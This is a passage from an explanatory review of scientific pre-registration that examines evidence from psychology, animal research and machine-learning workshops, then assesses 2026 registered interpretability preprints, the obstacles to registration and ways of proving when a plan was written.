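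Registration would improve reporting probably because researchers who have to state on a form how they will assign animals to groups must think about it before they start, and can later copy their answer into the paper. Interpretability researchers could benefit in the same way from a form with questions about the type of ablation and the controls. Better reporting would be a real improvement, but it is not the same as reducing false findings.

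The registrations did little to keep researchers to their plans. Published papers agreed with their protocols on 47.6% of the items checked and clearly disagreed on 28.2%, most often about secondary outcomes, measures to reduce bias and the number of animals. Mody and colleagues point out that researchers had justified very few of the deviations. They also note that the preprint's team updated its own registration to change how it scored quality, and did not make clear whether it did so before scoring began.

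### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

No one randomly assigned researchers to register in any of these comparisons. People who choose to register may be more careful, more worried about criticism or better at statistics, and might have done better work than others even without registering. Pairing papers on similar subjects removes some differences between the groups, but not these. The animal study comes closest to dealing with them, by comparing authors with themselves.

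Researchers may also register different kinds of questions from those they study in ordinary papers. Suppose two groups of psychologists are equally honest and careful, and both work with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If 90% of the first group's hypotheses are true and only half of the second group's are, the formula above gives positive results about 82% of the time for the first group and 48% for the second. If the first group published ordinary papers and the second published Registered Reports, the format would seem to have cut positive results by 34 points, even though the whole difference came from the choice of hypotheses.

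Registration became a requirement for the heart trials, which removes most of the worry that researchers who choose to register differ from those who don't. But the requirement took effect for everyone at about the same time, alongside other changes in medicine, so its effect is hard to isolate. A funder could measure the effect of registration much more clearly by requiring it from a random half of its grant-holders and paying independent teams to replicate the work of both halves.

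The share of positive results is also a flawed measure of what pre-registration achieved. A drop in positive results is an improvement only if the missing ones were false. Researchers with poor equipment and tiny samples would also report few positive results, as would researchers with bad hypotheses. The measure would be even worse for interpretability, because many papers describe a circuit or a feature without stating a hypothesis that the results could support.

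### A retracted paper about registration

A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, seemed to provide direct evidence that pre-registration works. Protzko and colleagues studied 16 new findings and reported that 86% of replications succeeded, a far higher rate than the Open Science Collaboration had found. They credited what they called rigour-enhancing practices: confirmatory tests, large samples, pre-registration and open methods. The head of the Center for Open Science was a co-author.

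Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the study's observational design "does not support its key causal claim", as quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). All 16 findings came from a project that used all four practices, so there was no comparison group without them. Even if the practices did raise the replication rate, nobody could tell whether registration had contributed or whether large samples accounted for the whole increase. Jessica (2023), in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, adds that the study measured replicability differently from earlier projects in several ways, so its 86% was not comparable with their lower figures.

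In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer report that the project originally set out to study whether merely investigating a phenomenon scientifically affects it. Replicability was not the planned outcome, and the team had not registered its analyses of replicability, although the paper said it had.

The journal retracted the paper in 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which mentions the missing registration, incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The retracted paper had recommended registration, which is supposed to discourage these practices.

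Jessica, a computer scientist who joined the investigation as a late reviewer, looked for the registrations that the paper said also existed for the pilot studies, but found only a handful. The pilots mattered because the findings had gone through them before the larger tests. If the team had dropped many ideas at that stage, the remaining ones would be more likely to replicate, and the 86% replication rate would describe a selected group. The paper sometimes counted from the pilots and sometimes from the later tests, so Jessica could not work out which findings the rate covered.

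One reader replied that many published papers make unjustified causal claims and contradict themselves, and that journals rarely retract them. That is fair, and the case is little evidence of how often researchers make false claims about registration. But because the project's plans and files were public, outsiders could compare them with the paper and prove, rather than merely suspect, that the central analysis was unplanned. The journal, however, had trusted the label "preregistered" before anyone made that comparison, even though two reviewers had complained about the lack of detail on the pilots. Jessica now tells researchers to register if they find it helpful, but not to expect registration to turn weak results into solid science.

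### The machine-learning workshops

Machine-learning researchers have tried something close to Registered Reports. Their main worry, unlike the psychologists', was that good ideas that fail are much harder to publish than papers that beat the previous best score on a standard benchmark, so other groups waste time trying ideas that have already failed. The organizers of three workshops wanted reviewers to judge the idea and the plan before anybody knew the results.

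*Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, by Henriques, Albanie and Bertinetto, invited papers for the first workshop, held at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2019. Authors had to submit a proposal without experiments by 20 July, and then had from 10 August to 26 October to run the experiments. The trial was small. ICCV's page *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) lists five papers, while VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, an index of computer-vision research, lists seven.

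The next year, the organizers moved to a larger setting at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, describe the NeurIPS workshop as a full pilot study that followed a successful small trial. At the workshop, on 11 December 2020, authors presented their proposals, and Joelle Pineau gave a talk on whether registration could make machine-learning research more reproducible. The following July, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues published 23 completed studies in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. At least one proposal from the workshop, a project on competing agents presented by Chase Dowling, is not in the volume.

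The third workshop took place at NeurIPS on 13 December 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues write in *The pre-registration workshop* that the 2020 pilot had gone well and that several people had asked them to repeat it. The organizers' website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, describes the two stages of review.

1. By 19 September, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages, with a detailed experimental plan and no results. Reviewers had a week to assess whether the plan could prove or disprove the hypotheses, and authors could then respond. The organizers announced their decisions on 22 October.
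2. Authors with an accepted proposal ran their experiments and submitted a full paper by 7 May 2022. Reviewers now had to judge whether the authors had made "a good-faith attempt" to carry out the plan. A negative result was no reason for rejection.

The organizers accepted ten proposals that year, fewer than half the number of papers completed from the year before. *Preface* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2022) introduces the 2022 volume of second-stage papers from the 2021 workshop.

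One of the workshop's ten proposals, *IteROAR* by Sebastian Palacio and colleagues, was about interpretability. It proposed a way to quantify the quality of feature importance methods, such as saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a network's decision. Pre-registration suits this subject because people who have spent months developing a saliency method have a motive to choose the measure that favours it, and a reviewer who sees the measure before the results can object.

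The full process took a year for one project by Eimear O'Sullivan. O'Sullivan had contributed a paper on locating facial landmarks to the 2019 workshop, and returned in December 2020 with *PCA Retargeting*, a proposal for converting an older kind of statistical model of 3D shapes into a neural network. The completed paper, written with Stefanos Zafeiriou, appeared in July 2021, and O'Sullivan presented it at the workshop that December. Carianne Martinez followed the same route with a study of what happens when a trained network is given data unlike its training data, and also reviewed for the 2021 workshop. At least a few researchers therefore found the process worth repeating or supporting.

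In both the 2019 invitation and the 2021 website, the organizers mistakenly promised that separating hypotheses from their confirmation would raise the statistical significance of the results. Registration changes what a p-value means rather than its size, and registered studies may well have larger p-values on average, because the researchers cannot pick the smallest.

The organizers opened the 2021 workshop with a summary of the positive and negative results from earlier years, according to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), and later held a panel on the 2020 authors' experiences. They had good reason to call the pilot a success in one sense, because twenty-three teams took a machine-learning study from an accepted plan to a published paper within months. This answers the objection that the field moves too fast for pre-registration. The workshops provide much less evidence about whether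 pre-registration makes results more reliable. The authors were volunteers, the organizers did not compare their papers with similar unregistered ones, and nobody could check whether a team had already tried the experiment before submitting its proposal. A workshop paper also brings less prestige than a main-conference paper, so the authors already had less to gain from a positive result.

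## What the registered interpretability studies of 2026 did and found

The interpretability researchers who registered studies in 2026 mostly worked without the organizers, reviewers and publisher that the machine-learning workshops needed. They saved their predictions and pass criteria in their own files, usually under version control, then ran the tests and posted a preprint comparing the predictions with the results. At least seven preprints from 2026 describe some version of this procedure, and all seven report predictions that failed or whose tests were inconclusive.

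### Sign errors in mathematics

A language model can get a long calculation right except for a single plus or minus sign. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, give the example of Qwen-2.5-72B, which answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus where it needed a plus. They wanted to know where in a network the sign comes from, and whether intervening there would change it. They tested five open models on determinants of 4 × 4 matrices, which involve adding and subtracting terms in a fixed pattern, and on integration by parts, a calculus method in which each step brings in a new minus sign.

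The team used 1,000 of the models' solutions for exploration, some with sign errors and some correct. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model favoured the sign it went on to write. They also picked out a few late layers that seemed to write the sign, and a direction in the activations that represented minus. They set aside another 2,253 solutions for testing.

Before testing a model on its held-out solutions, they committed the solutions, the chosen layers and a written plan to version control. The plan contained six predictions:

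1. The model settles on the sign in its later layers.
2. The chosen layers push towards the sign that the model writes.
3. A single direction separates minus from plus.
4. Removing that direction weakens the wrong sign.
5. Correct answers respond in a specified way when the team manipulates the sign.
6. Steering against the minus direction changes wrong signs, while an equally strong push in a random direction does nothing.

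The plan predicted little or no effect for one model, Phi-4, in the last three tests. The table's two right-hand columns show how many wrongly written minus signs in the held-out solutions changed under the strongest steering.

| Model | Plan frozen | Confirmed | Near miss | Missed | Determinants changed | Integrals changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31 August | 6 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 93% |
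| Qwen-2.5-72B | 31 August | 5 | 0 | 1 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13 September | 1 | 4 | 0 | 41% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14 September | 5 | 1 | 0 | 34% | 70% |
| Phi-4-14B | 15 September | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

In total, 23 of 29 predictions passed. Gemma has only five predictions because the team withdrew one pass criterion on the day it froze the plan, before measuring anything. The 93% for Llama is rough because it represents 13 of only 14 cases.

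The paper's title comes from its results on Phi-4. In almost all of Phi-4's errors, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the network, yet steering there changed hardly any signs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to Phi-4's much larger margin in favour of the wrong sign and to the fact that it wrote the sign across about 15 layers. The second explanation makes the title debatable. "Localized" here means that the decision came late, but a sceptic could say that a mechanism spread over about 15 of a model's 40 layers is not well localized. The team registered the measure, but registration could not settle whether "localized" was the right name for it.

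In Llama, steering also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs to plus signs and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, so the direction represents "minus" regardless of whether minus is correct.

The figure of 23 depends on some generous scoring. The team counts Llama's steering prediction, although it was not in the frozen plan and they label it exploratory. Phi-4's first prediction passed although the integrals reached only 92.2% against a criterion of 95%, because the plan judged the two tasks together. A similar shortfall in Mistral counted as a near miss. Leaving out the Llama result and treating Phi-4 like Mistral would give 21 of 28. In both Gemma and Qwen, the result at the main layers was the opposite of the third prediction, but the team called it a near miss in one and a miss in the other.

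A more serious discrepancy concerns Gemma. The main text reports results for layers 58 and 60 and describes those layers as frozen in advance. According to the appendix, the registered layers were 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The appendix scores most of Gemma's predictions as near misses for this reason. A reader of the main text could not have noticed the discrepancy without the registration.

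### Sealed tests on simulated fluids

Researchers may conclude that a network has learned some physics if a probe can read a physical quantity from its activations. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) tested this idea in three registered studies of small networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. Modgil opened the test data for each study only once. In the later two, the software loaded the data only if the plan was already in version control and unaltered.

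The first study compared two networks of the same design, one trained to predict how a fluid flow develops and one untrained. Modgil listed five quantities and required at least three to be clearly easier to read from the trained network. One of the three had to be the share of the fluid's area where rotation dominates, so that a network could not pass just by tracking how strong the flow was.

The trained network did clearly better than the untrained one on three quantities, but not on the rotating area. A probe explained 51% of the variation in that area for the trained network and 46% for the untrained one. The trained network also failed two other criteria, and the registered verdict was "not supported". Without the strict condition about rotation, the verdict would have been "partially supported". That condition gave the right answer here, because otherwise a network trained on invented,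 non-physical dynamics would also have met the three-of-five criterion, as would one that had only ever seen single frames.

The second study grew out of an unplanned result in the first. Enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid is rotating, was unusually prominent in the activations of a network that generated future frames. One of the main patterns in the activations followed enstrophy closely, so a researcher could find it without labels. Modgil explored this on new data and then registered two main predictions, each for two types of network.

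The first prediction was that networks trained to reproduce a picture of the flow would make enstrophy prominent, with a correlation of at least 0.70. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network. The second prediction was that VICReg, a training penalty that keeps activations varied and uncorrelated, would lower the correlation by at least 0.20. It fell by 0.34 in one type of network but only 0.15 in the other, so the prediction failed and the verdict was "partially supported".

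The networks from the exploratory phase would have passed, since the second type showed a fall of 0.26 on the same sealed data. But Modgil had trained new networks for the test from different random starting points, and they behaved differently. Testing the original networks on held-out prompts would not have revealed that the earlier result depended partly on which training runs Modgil happened to explore.

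In the third study, Modgil tried to build networks with "dials", directions in the activations that each change one property of the output. One dial was meant to control the overall strength of the flow and the other its shape, meaning the balance between large and small swirls. The final design had produced both dials in all three exploratory training runs. The plan required at least four of five new runs to produce both, but three did. That result is compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 95%.

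Afterwards, Modgil found that a different method of finding the shape dial worked in both of the failed runs, so every run had a usable pair of dials by one method or the other. Modgil reports this result but does not count it, because accepting either method gives each run two chances to pass.

The claim in the paper's title comes largely from exploration. In networks left over from earlier work, Modgil found a direction that predicted the flow's shape almost perfectly, but pushing the activations along it barely changed the output. The paper labels this result exploratory, but a reader who sees "Pre-Registered Tests" in the subtitle could easily assume it was pre-registered.

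### A reversed prediction about sparse autoencoder features

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, measured a version of holonomy inside Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is the rotation that curvature causes when an arrow is carried around a closed loop. On a globe, for example, an arrow carried around a small loop and kept as straight as possible returns pointing in a slightly different direction. Richards used tiny loops in the activations at layer 12 and divided each rotation by the area of the loop.

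Each loop lay in a flat plane fixed by two directions. Richards first predicted that holonomy would be larger when both directions were active sparse autoencoder features than when one was active and the other inactive. If so, holonomy might show where a model encodes meaning most densely. The second prediction concerned the size of the activation within the plane. The third was that holonomy would rise steadily from random planes to mixed planes to fully active ones. Richards took 2,340 measurements, using 390 passages of text, three kinds of plane and two sizes.

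The plan set a minimum effect of 25%, which is ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223 on the analysis's log scale. A prediction passed if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above this minimum and failed if the whole interval lay below it. The result was inconclusive if the interval included the minimum.

| Registered prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active planes have more holonomy than mixed ones | −0.294 | −0.440 to −0.149 | Falsified |
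| Larger activations have more holonomy | −0.094 | −0.227 to 0.039 | Falsified |
| Holonomy rises from random to mixed to active | None | None | Undefined |

The active planes had about a quarter less holonomy than the mixed ones, the opposite of what Richards expected. The third prediction remained undecided because activations in the random planes were too small for a fair comparison, a possibility the plan had allowed for.

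This was a hard test to pass. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.074. For a 90% chance of passing, the true effect would have had to be about

0.223 + 3.25 × 0.074 ≈ 0.46,

which is an increase of nearly 60%. "Falsified" is also a strong word for the second verdict, since the interval still allows an increase of up to 4%. The data rule out a large effect of size, not every effect.

Richards fixed the analysis first, so nobody can suspect that the reversal came from trying several analyses and picking the most surprising. It is much less clear what the reversal means. The active planes used the strongest suitable pair of features, whereas the mixed planes included a feature that was switched off, so the difference may reflect strength of activation rather than meaning. In a check added after the plan was frozen, Richards found that the measurement stretched and skewed the directions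 as well as rotating them. This distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the main comparison. The measure may therefore be faulty in a way that the plan could not reveal, like the measure that missed the French wine neuron. Richards does not conclude that meaning reduces holonomy, and proposes a new experiment with features matched for strength.

### Four other studies

Engineers can combine two specialized versions of a model by adding both sets of weight changes to the original. When the merged model performs badly, researchers usually look for interference, meaning whatever happens inside the merged model beyond the sum of the two changes. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested whether the most direct measure of interference tracks how well a merge works, and found that it does not. In merges that had collapsed, erasing all of this interference repaired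 none of the damage and met none of the registered thresholds for a repair.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asks how to tell whether a model has worked out an intermediate value, such as the first sum in a two-step problem. A probe that seems to read the sum may only be picking up the numbers in the question. Merin compares prompts that differ in a single word or digit, and checks each method on cases with a known answer. One method failed its check because it did not detect a value that Qwen2.5-7B was about to write. Merin worked out why in an exploratory analysis, then designed a replacement and froze it before testing it on two new cases, both of which it passed.

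Heap and colleagues had found that automated scores for feature explanations could be as high for random networks as for trained ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a rule can score well without looking at the explanation. In one common test, a language model sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the explanation. Passages where the right answer was "no" had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 where it was "yes". Averaged over "yes" and "no" passages, a rule that only counted marks was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models.

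That rule needed one number from the process that made the test. Chen searched for rules that didn't need it, found one that scored 90.5%, and froze it before testing it on 500 new features. It scored 90.2% on these, compared with 84.4% for the language models. This is an exemplary use of registration because Chen found the rule by searching and then ran a test it could have failed.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studies which rules a network keeps as training continues. For each of seven groups of predictions, its plan named a result that would refute the group.

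| Study | Held | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, the first 14 predictions | 7 | 4 | 3, which held only in part |
| Merin, main tests | The test of whether a model uses a value, and the replacement test of whether it computed one | The original test of whether a model computed a value | Whether one model, Ouro-1.4B, uses the sum it seems to compute |
| Chen, selected tests | The mark-counting rule on 500 new features | That a scorer trained on these passages would keep half its score with a blank explanation (it kept 12%) | Whether the flaw changes which features score highest |
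| *Natural Ungrokking*, seven refuting results | 5 did not occur | 2 occurred | Single predictions that failed a validity check count neither way |

The rows are not comparable because Zhu counts predictions, while Merin lists dozens of analyses in an appendix without totaling them. Merin labels each analysis as registered, exploratory, post hoc or pilot, and sometimes notes having written down how to interpret a post hoc result before seeing it. Readers can therefore see how much planning lay behind any claim in the paper, which is probably more useful than a total.

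### How demanding the predictions were

A high pass rate means little if the predictions were easy. Zhu gave probabilities for ten of the first 14 predictions, which help show how difficult they were. They ranged from 45% to 70% and averaged 60%, so about six of the ten should have held. Five did, and one held in part, so Zhu was about as accurate as the probabilities implied, on predictions that could easily have failed. Zhu labelled the other four only "high", and one of those was just that the numerical checks would pass.

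Some of the criteria in the sign study were easy to meet. For Llama, the second prediction required only that two layers push towards the written sign on average, and a layer with no tendency either way would pass that test half the time. The steering criterion for Gemma required changes in at least 5% of cases, and the result was 27%. Others were only narrowly met. Qwen had to settle on the sign late in at least 60% of its errors, and it did so in 90 of 147 (61.2%), so two fewer cases would have put it below the threshold.

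Pilot runs influenced most of the plans for which details are available. Agarwal and colleagues froze the plans for the five models over two weeks and used what they learned from the earlier models to set criteria for the later ones. Their prediction that Phi-4 would resist steering probably came from the exploratory solutions, where the same edit changed only 2 of 91 wrong minus signs. The prediction was a good one to test, but it was that a known pattern would recur, and it did not come from a theory of which models resist. Zhu wrote six predictions after seeing two pilot runs. Modgil made about 70 pilot runs before the first study, and nobody can reproduce them from the public files.

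Pilot runs can improve a plan, and they are harmless if the test uses new data. Richards used a separate set of passages to work out how many measurements the study needed. Chen compared two scorers on 40 neurons before registering the comparison for 400, then showed that the result held without the original 40.

Merin's paper has the clearest case of a pilot result lowering the threshold for success. In one study, a probe's score had to exceed what copied digits alone could explain by at least 0.15. The margin was 0.118, and Merin recorded the result as unclear. Merin then registered a second study with a threshold of 0.025. The word problems passed but would have failed the original threshold, and plain addition failed even the new one. Both numbers are in the appendix. A reader who saw only the second registration would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

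### Amendments and failed predictions

The researchers made most of their amendments before they had the data. Modgil changed the first plan seven minutes after committing it, limiting a rule to the networks it was meant for. Richards found that the plan's estimate of how much the measurements varied was taken at the wrong point in the network, and corrected it using only the passages reserved for pilot work. Zhu kept every version of the plan, numbered 1.0 to 1.6, with a note of what had changed.

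Later changes need more care. In one of Merin's registered tests, the frozen code required the model to answer 90% of the problems correctly, although the written plan set the threshold at 50%. Merin corrected the threshold after the first run and did not change the statistics. In another test, a model answered 78% of the problems correctly where the plan required 80%, so its result did not count. After seeing that outcome, Merin registered a replacement model but did not change the method being tested. Both decisions look reasonable, but each was also an opportunity to keep trying until something worked. Readers can judge that risk because Merin listed the changes.

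Failed predictions changed the conclusion of Zhu's study. Zhu had expected interference to form more strongly with plain prompts than with prompts wrapped in an instruction template, but the opposite happened in all three sets of training runs. Zhu recorded the failure and registered new predictions about why the template seemed to hide interference, and these held. Zhu had also thought it slightly more likely than not that one of the original measurements was real, but a later audit showed that 75% to 90% of it was rounding error. In the finished paper, Zhu warns against relying on the kind of measurement the study set out to examine.

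Agarwal and colleagues changed less. They attributed Gemma's near misses to the choice of layers, and interpreted Qwen's miss as a sign that the computation is spread across several layers. Both explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing the results, so they are new hypotheses. The team could test them by registering the better layers and collecting new errors from the two models.

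These studies show that registered predictions in interpretability can fail, and that researchers will publish the failures. Researchers have one less reason to hide a negative result when they can post it as a preprint without persuading a journal to accept it. Nobody knows how many others froze a plan in 2026, disliked the outcome and posted nothing. The studies also don't show that registration made the findings more accurate, because there is no matched set of unregistered studies to compare them with.

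### Who did the work, and how common it is

Most of the authors work alone or in small groups. Merin and Richards are independent researchers, Zhu is at UNSW Sydney, and Agarwal and colleagues are at Missouri University of Science and Technology and NED University in Karachi. Modgil lists Modint Intelligence as an affiliation, and Chen lists Dimension Gate. None of them lists a major AI laboratory. The six papers described here are all preprints, and none is presented as peer-reviewed.

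AI systems did much of the work in at least one case. Modgil chose the research question and approved each hypothesis and rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted the registrations, wrote and ran the experiments, kept the log and supplied most of the probabilities attached to the predictions. The three studies took about two weeks and 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card. Richards used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the design, write code and criticize the results, but set the hypotheses and thresholds personally. Zhu used language models to help with code, analysis and drafting.

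An agent that can draft a plan and keep a log removes much of the tedium of registration. It can also run hundreds of pilot experiments before anyone writes the plan, so disclosing pilot runs, as Vaccaro asks, becomes more important as agents do more of the work.

All seven papers describe records that the researchers kept themselves. How far outsiders can trust the dates on such records is a separate question. The records vary considerably. Richards deposited the frozen files in a public archive, and Modgil published fingerprints of the trained networks. Chen's registration file was not yet public when the preprint appeared on 1 December.

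At least seven interpretability preprints from 2026 were registered, but the share is unknown. Calculating it would require listing the year's interpretability preprints and checking each one for a plan that predates the results. A search for "preregistered" would miss papers that describe their predictions only as frozen, and would include papers that registered only one minor analysis out of many. It is also unclear whether some studies, such as those of merged models or simulated fluids, count as interpretability.

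Pre-registration has grown since 2021, when van Miltenburg and colleagues could find only two registered papers in language processing. By the end of 2026, registered interpretability studies were no longer very rare, but there is no evidence that registration had become usual.

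## Why few interpretability papers are registered

Nobody seems to have surveyed interpretability researchers about registration, so most explanations for its rarity are guesses. Animal research, where registration is also rare, offers better evidence. *The long horizon of animal study preregistration* (Pellegrini and Toelch, 2026) reports that researchers had registered only 550 animal studies worldwide as of 2025, and contrasts this with a German survey in which 62% of psychology researchers had experience of registering. In November 2026, Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues still described uptake in the life sciences as low in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, and asked whether a different format would suit biologists better.

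For *A survey of researchers' attitudes to preregistration in animal research*, Priboi, Mayer and colleagues (2026) invited everyone directing an animal experiment in Switzerland to answer questions about registration, and 418 did. Only 10% had ever registered a study, and 39% had never heard of it. The table compares the obstacles newcomers expected with the problems experienced researchers had met.

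| Obstacle, in the survey by Priboi and colleagues | Expected by those who had never registered | Met by those who had |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | 77.6% | 60% |
| Time | 71.4% | 40% |
| Too little flexibility | 65.7% | 26.7% |
| Being unable to make necessary changes | 52.4% | 20% |

Researchers reported expected obstacles much more often than actual ones, especially obstacles involving flexibility. But the right-hand column covers at most 42 people, and researchers whose work suits registration are more likely to have tried it. Lack of awareness probably matters less in interpretability, since Nanda, Olah and Jermyn all mention pre-registration in their advice to the field.

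### Fast experiments and changing plans

The Swiss researchers who had registered studies spent a median of 11 hours registering each one. That adds little to an animal experiment lasting months, but it is far longer than an ablation that takes minutes. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that registration added little work to their own projects, partly because researchers who need ethics approval have to write a similar description anyway. Interpretability researchers seldom need ethics approval, so they would have to write the description just for the registration.

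But registration can be quick. *LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that translates questions into database queries, lists when the team committed each plan and its first result. One test took seven minutes from plan to result, and a round of tuning took three minutes. For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the researchers committed two plans, then ran both pilot experiments and wrote their verdicts in about 15 minutes.

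Both teams kept their own records, which is faster than using a registry. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) describes a plan submitted to OSF on 8 October. OSF approved it two days later, according to its log, but by then the team had accessed the data. Researchers who can test an idea in a morning are unlikely to wait two days for an official record, so speed does seem to be an obstacle to using a registry, though not to writing a plan.

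Researchers who study data visualization also commonly complain that plans change too often. *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (Besançon, Nosek and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 panel on preregistration. One panelist, Miriah Meyer, argued that design work changes constantly, and that registration could do harm by imposing the values of hypothesis testing on such work. Another, Tamarinde Haven, called registration "a plan, not a prison". Besançon and colleagues agree with Haven that plans can change, but think registration has less to offer design studies than controlled experiments.

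Some researchers have found ways to register plans that change quickly. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of language models that recommend non-existent software packages, committed its plan on the day it began checking packages. It left the plan unedited and recorded 20 changes in a separate log, 13 of them before the first check, six before any group results and one after the analysis. *Patching the Protocol* (2026) recommends a similar log, in which each entry states how the change affects data already collected and nobody edits old entries. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, suggest registering in increments as a project moves from exploration to confirmation.

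Pre-registration is also possible in a fast-moving project. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), a study of how a model settles on its answers, one registered test overturned a headline finding that was two days old. Researchers who don't yet have a hypothesis have little to register, but frequent changes to a project are a weak reason for not having a plan by the final ablation.

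### Requirements and credit

A researcher who registers does extra work and gives up some freedom to present the results favorably, while a competitor who doesn't register can still publish. There is fairly good evidence that requirements affect whether researchers register. Pellegrini and Toelch say that clinical researchers widely adopted registration after the editors of a leading medical journal made it a condition of publication. In the Swiss survey, 48% of researchers said their institution's policies influenced whether they registered, and 36% named funders' guidelines, but 28% said nobody influenced the decision.

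In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found that papers in natural language processing, too, hardly ever mentioned pre-registration, and they knew of no journal in the field that offered Registered Reports. They also observed that the field was rapidly adopting reproducibility checklists, and one of its main conferences had required authors to fill one in the year before. Researchers in the field therefore accepted some extra paperwork when a conference asked for it.

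In 2026, Vaccaro was still asking conferences to consider a separate track for registered studies. The machine-learning workshops had offered one, but they had less prestige than the main conferences. Lack of credit can't fully explain why so few interpretability papers are registered, since the researchers who registered studies in 2026 had no promise of publication. Most of them worked outside well-known laboratories and may have had more to gain from showing that their results were trustworthy.

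### Held-out data, qualitative findings and shared code

Machine-learning researchers already use held-out test sets to guard against overfitting, so they may feel that registration adds nothing, though nobody seems to have surveyed them about this. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments on language models often have no test set to hold out, because the experiment is the evaluation. Interpretability researchers can usually hold out some prompts, but they can still choose the measure after seeing the results.

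Many interpretability findings are descriptions, such as an account of what a feature responds to. Haven helped develop a registration form for qualitative research, and van Miltenburg and colleagues explain that its designers see a registration as a document that researchers update as they learn. Even so, visualization researchers have rarely used these forms, according to Besançon and colleagues, which suggests that the lack of a suitable form is not the main obstacle. A paper that only describes features might be unregistered because it is qualitative, but many papers also report ablations, which are controlled experiments.

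The remaining explanation is that researchers see less need to register a study when anyone who doubts the result can rerun the code. Besançon and colleagues write that researchers in empirical computer science often consider a replication crisis in their field unlikely, although few of them attempt or publish replications. Bai and colleagues found that shared code often fails to run. Trust in replication may well discourage registration, but the evidence is indirect.

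### Proving when a plan was written

Researchers who register their hypotheses may still find it hard to prove that they did so in advance. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested how well 49 language models provide emotional support. They recorded ten hypotheses before collecting any test data, but the records were internal, and they acknowledge that the timestamps "are not externally auditable". They ask readers to rely instead on complete reporting, with a verdict for every hypothesis.

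Several other teams make similar admissions. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls its registration "self-asserted" because it rests on a private commit. The record was still useful to the team. The script that computed the verdict did not follow the registered rule, and the team committed a correction 42 seconds after the verdict and could tell from the written rule which version was right.

A tool for enforcing pre-registration can also fail. The researchers who tested the compression methods wrote a program to block publication of any study without an earlier plan, but they never connected it, so it had no effect.

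A researcher can provide better evidence by publishing a hash, or fingerprint, of the plan first and the plan itself later. Anyone can then confirm that the text has not changed, and the researcher can keep the contents secret in the meantime. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hashed 900 questions before querying any model and registered the study publicly, but released only 100 of the questions so that future models would not be trained on the rest.

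A hash can show that a plan came before the results only if the hash is public before the results exist. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) prints the hash of its plan. The plan's date appears only in a private repository, so readers can check that a copy is genuine but not when it was written. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a more independent method, which records hashes in the public Bitcoin ledger. For three parts of that study, the ledger entry came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to trust the team's own logs for those parts. A delay of a few minutes would hardly matter in an experiment lasting months.

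A researcher can also publish several hashes and reveal only one. Five yes-or-no predictions have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. Someone who published a hash for each set could later reveal only the correct one and appear to have predicted all five results.

A public registry makes this harder because people can search it. Mellor and Zaringhalam explain in *The Benefits of Study Registries for Transparent and Discoverable Research* that OSF tracks any changes to a plan and preserves the original. A researcher can withdraw a public registration but not delete it. However, readers cannot see a registration while it is under embargo, so they may not know how many the same researcher has filed.

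A fast-moving project can combine private and public records. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files with OSF at four milestones and recorded the changes between them in a private repository. Outsiders can verify the milestones and have to trust the researchers only about what happened in between.

Even with a reliable date, a registration is of little use if its plan is vague. Waldron and Allen examined 300 registrations, which ranged from brief notes on a hypothesis to complete protocols. They worry that registering a hypothesis without a detailed method could even encourage researchers to design a study that will confirm it.

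### Proving that nobody ran the test first

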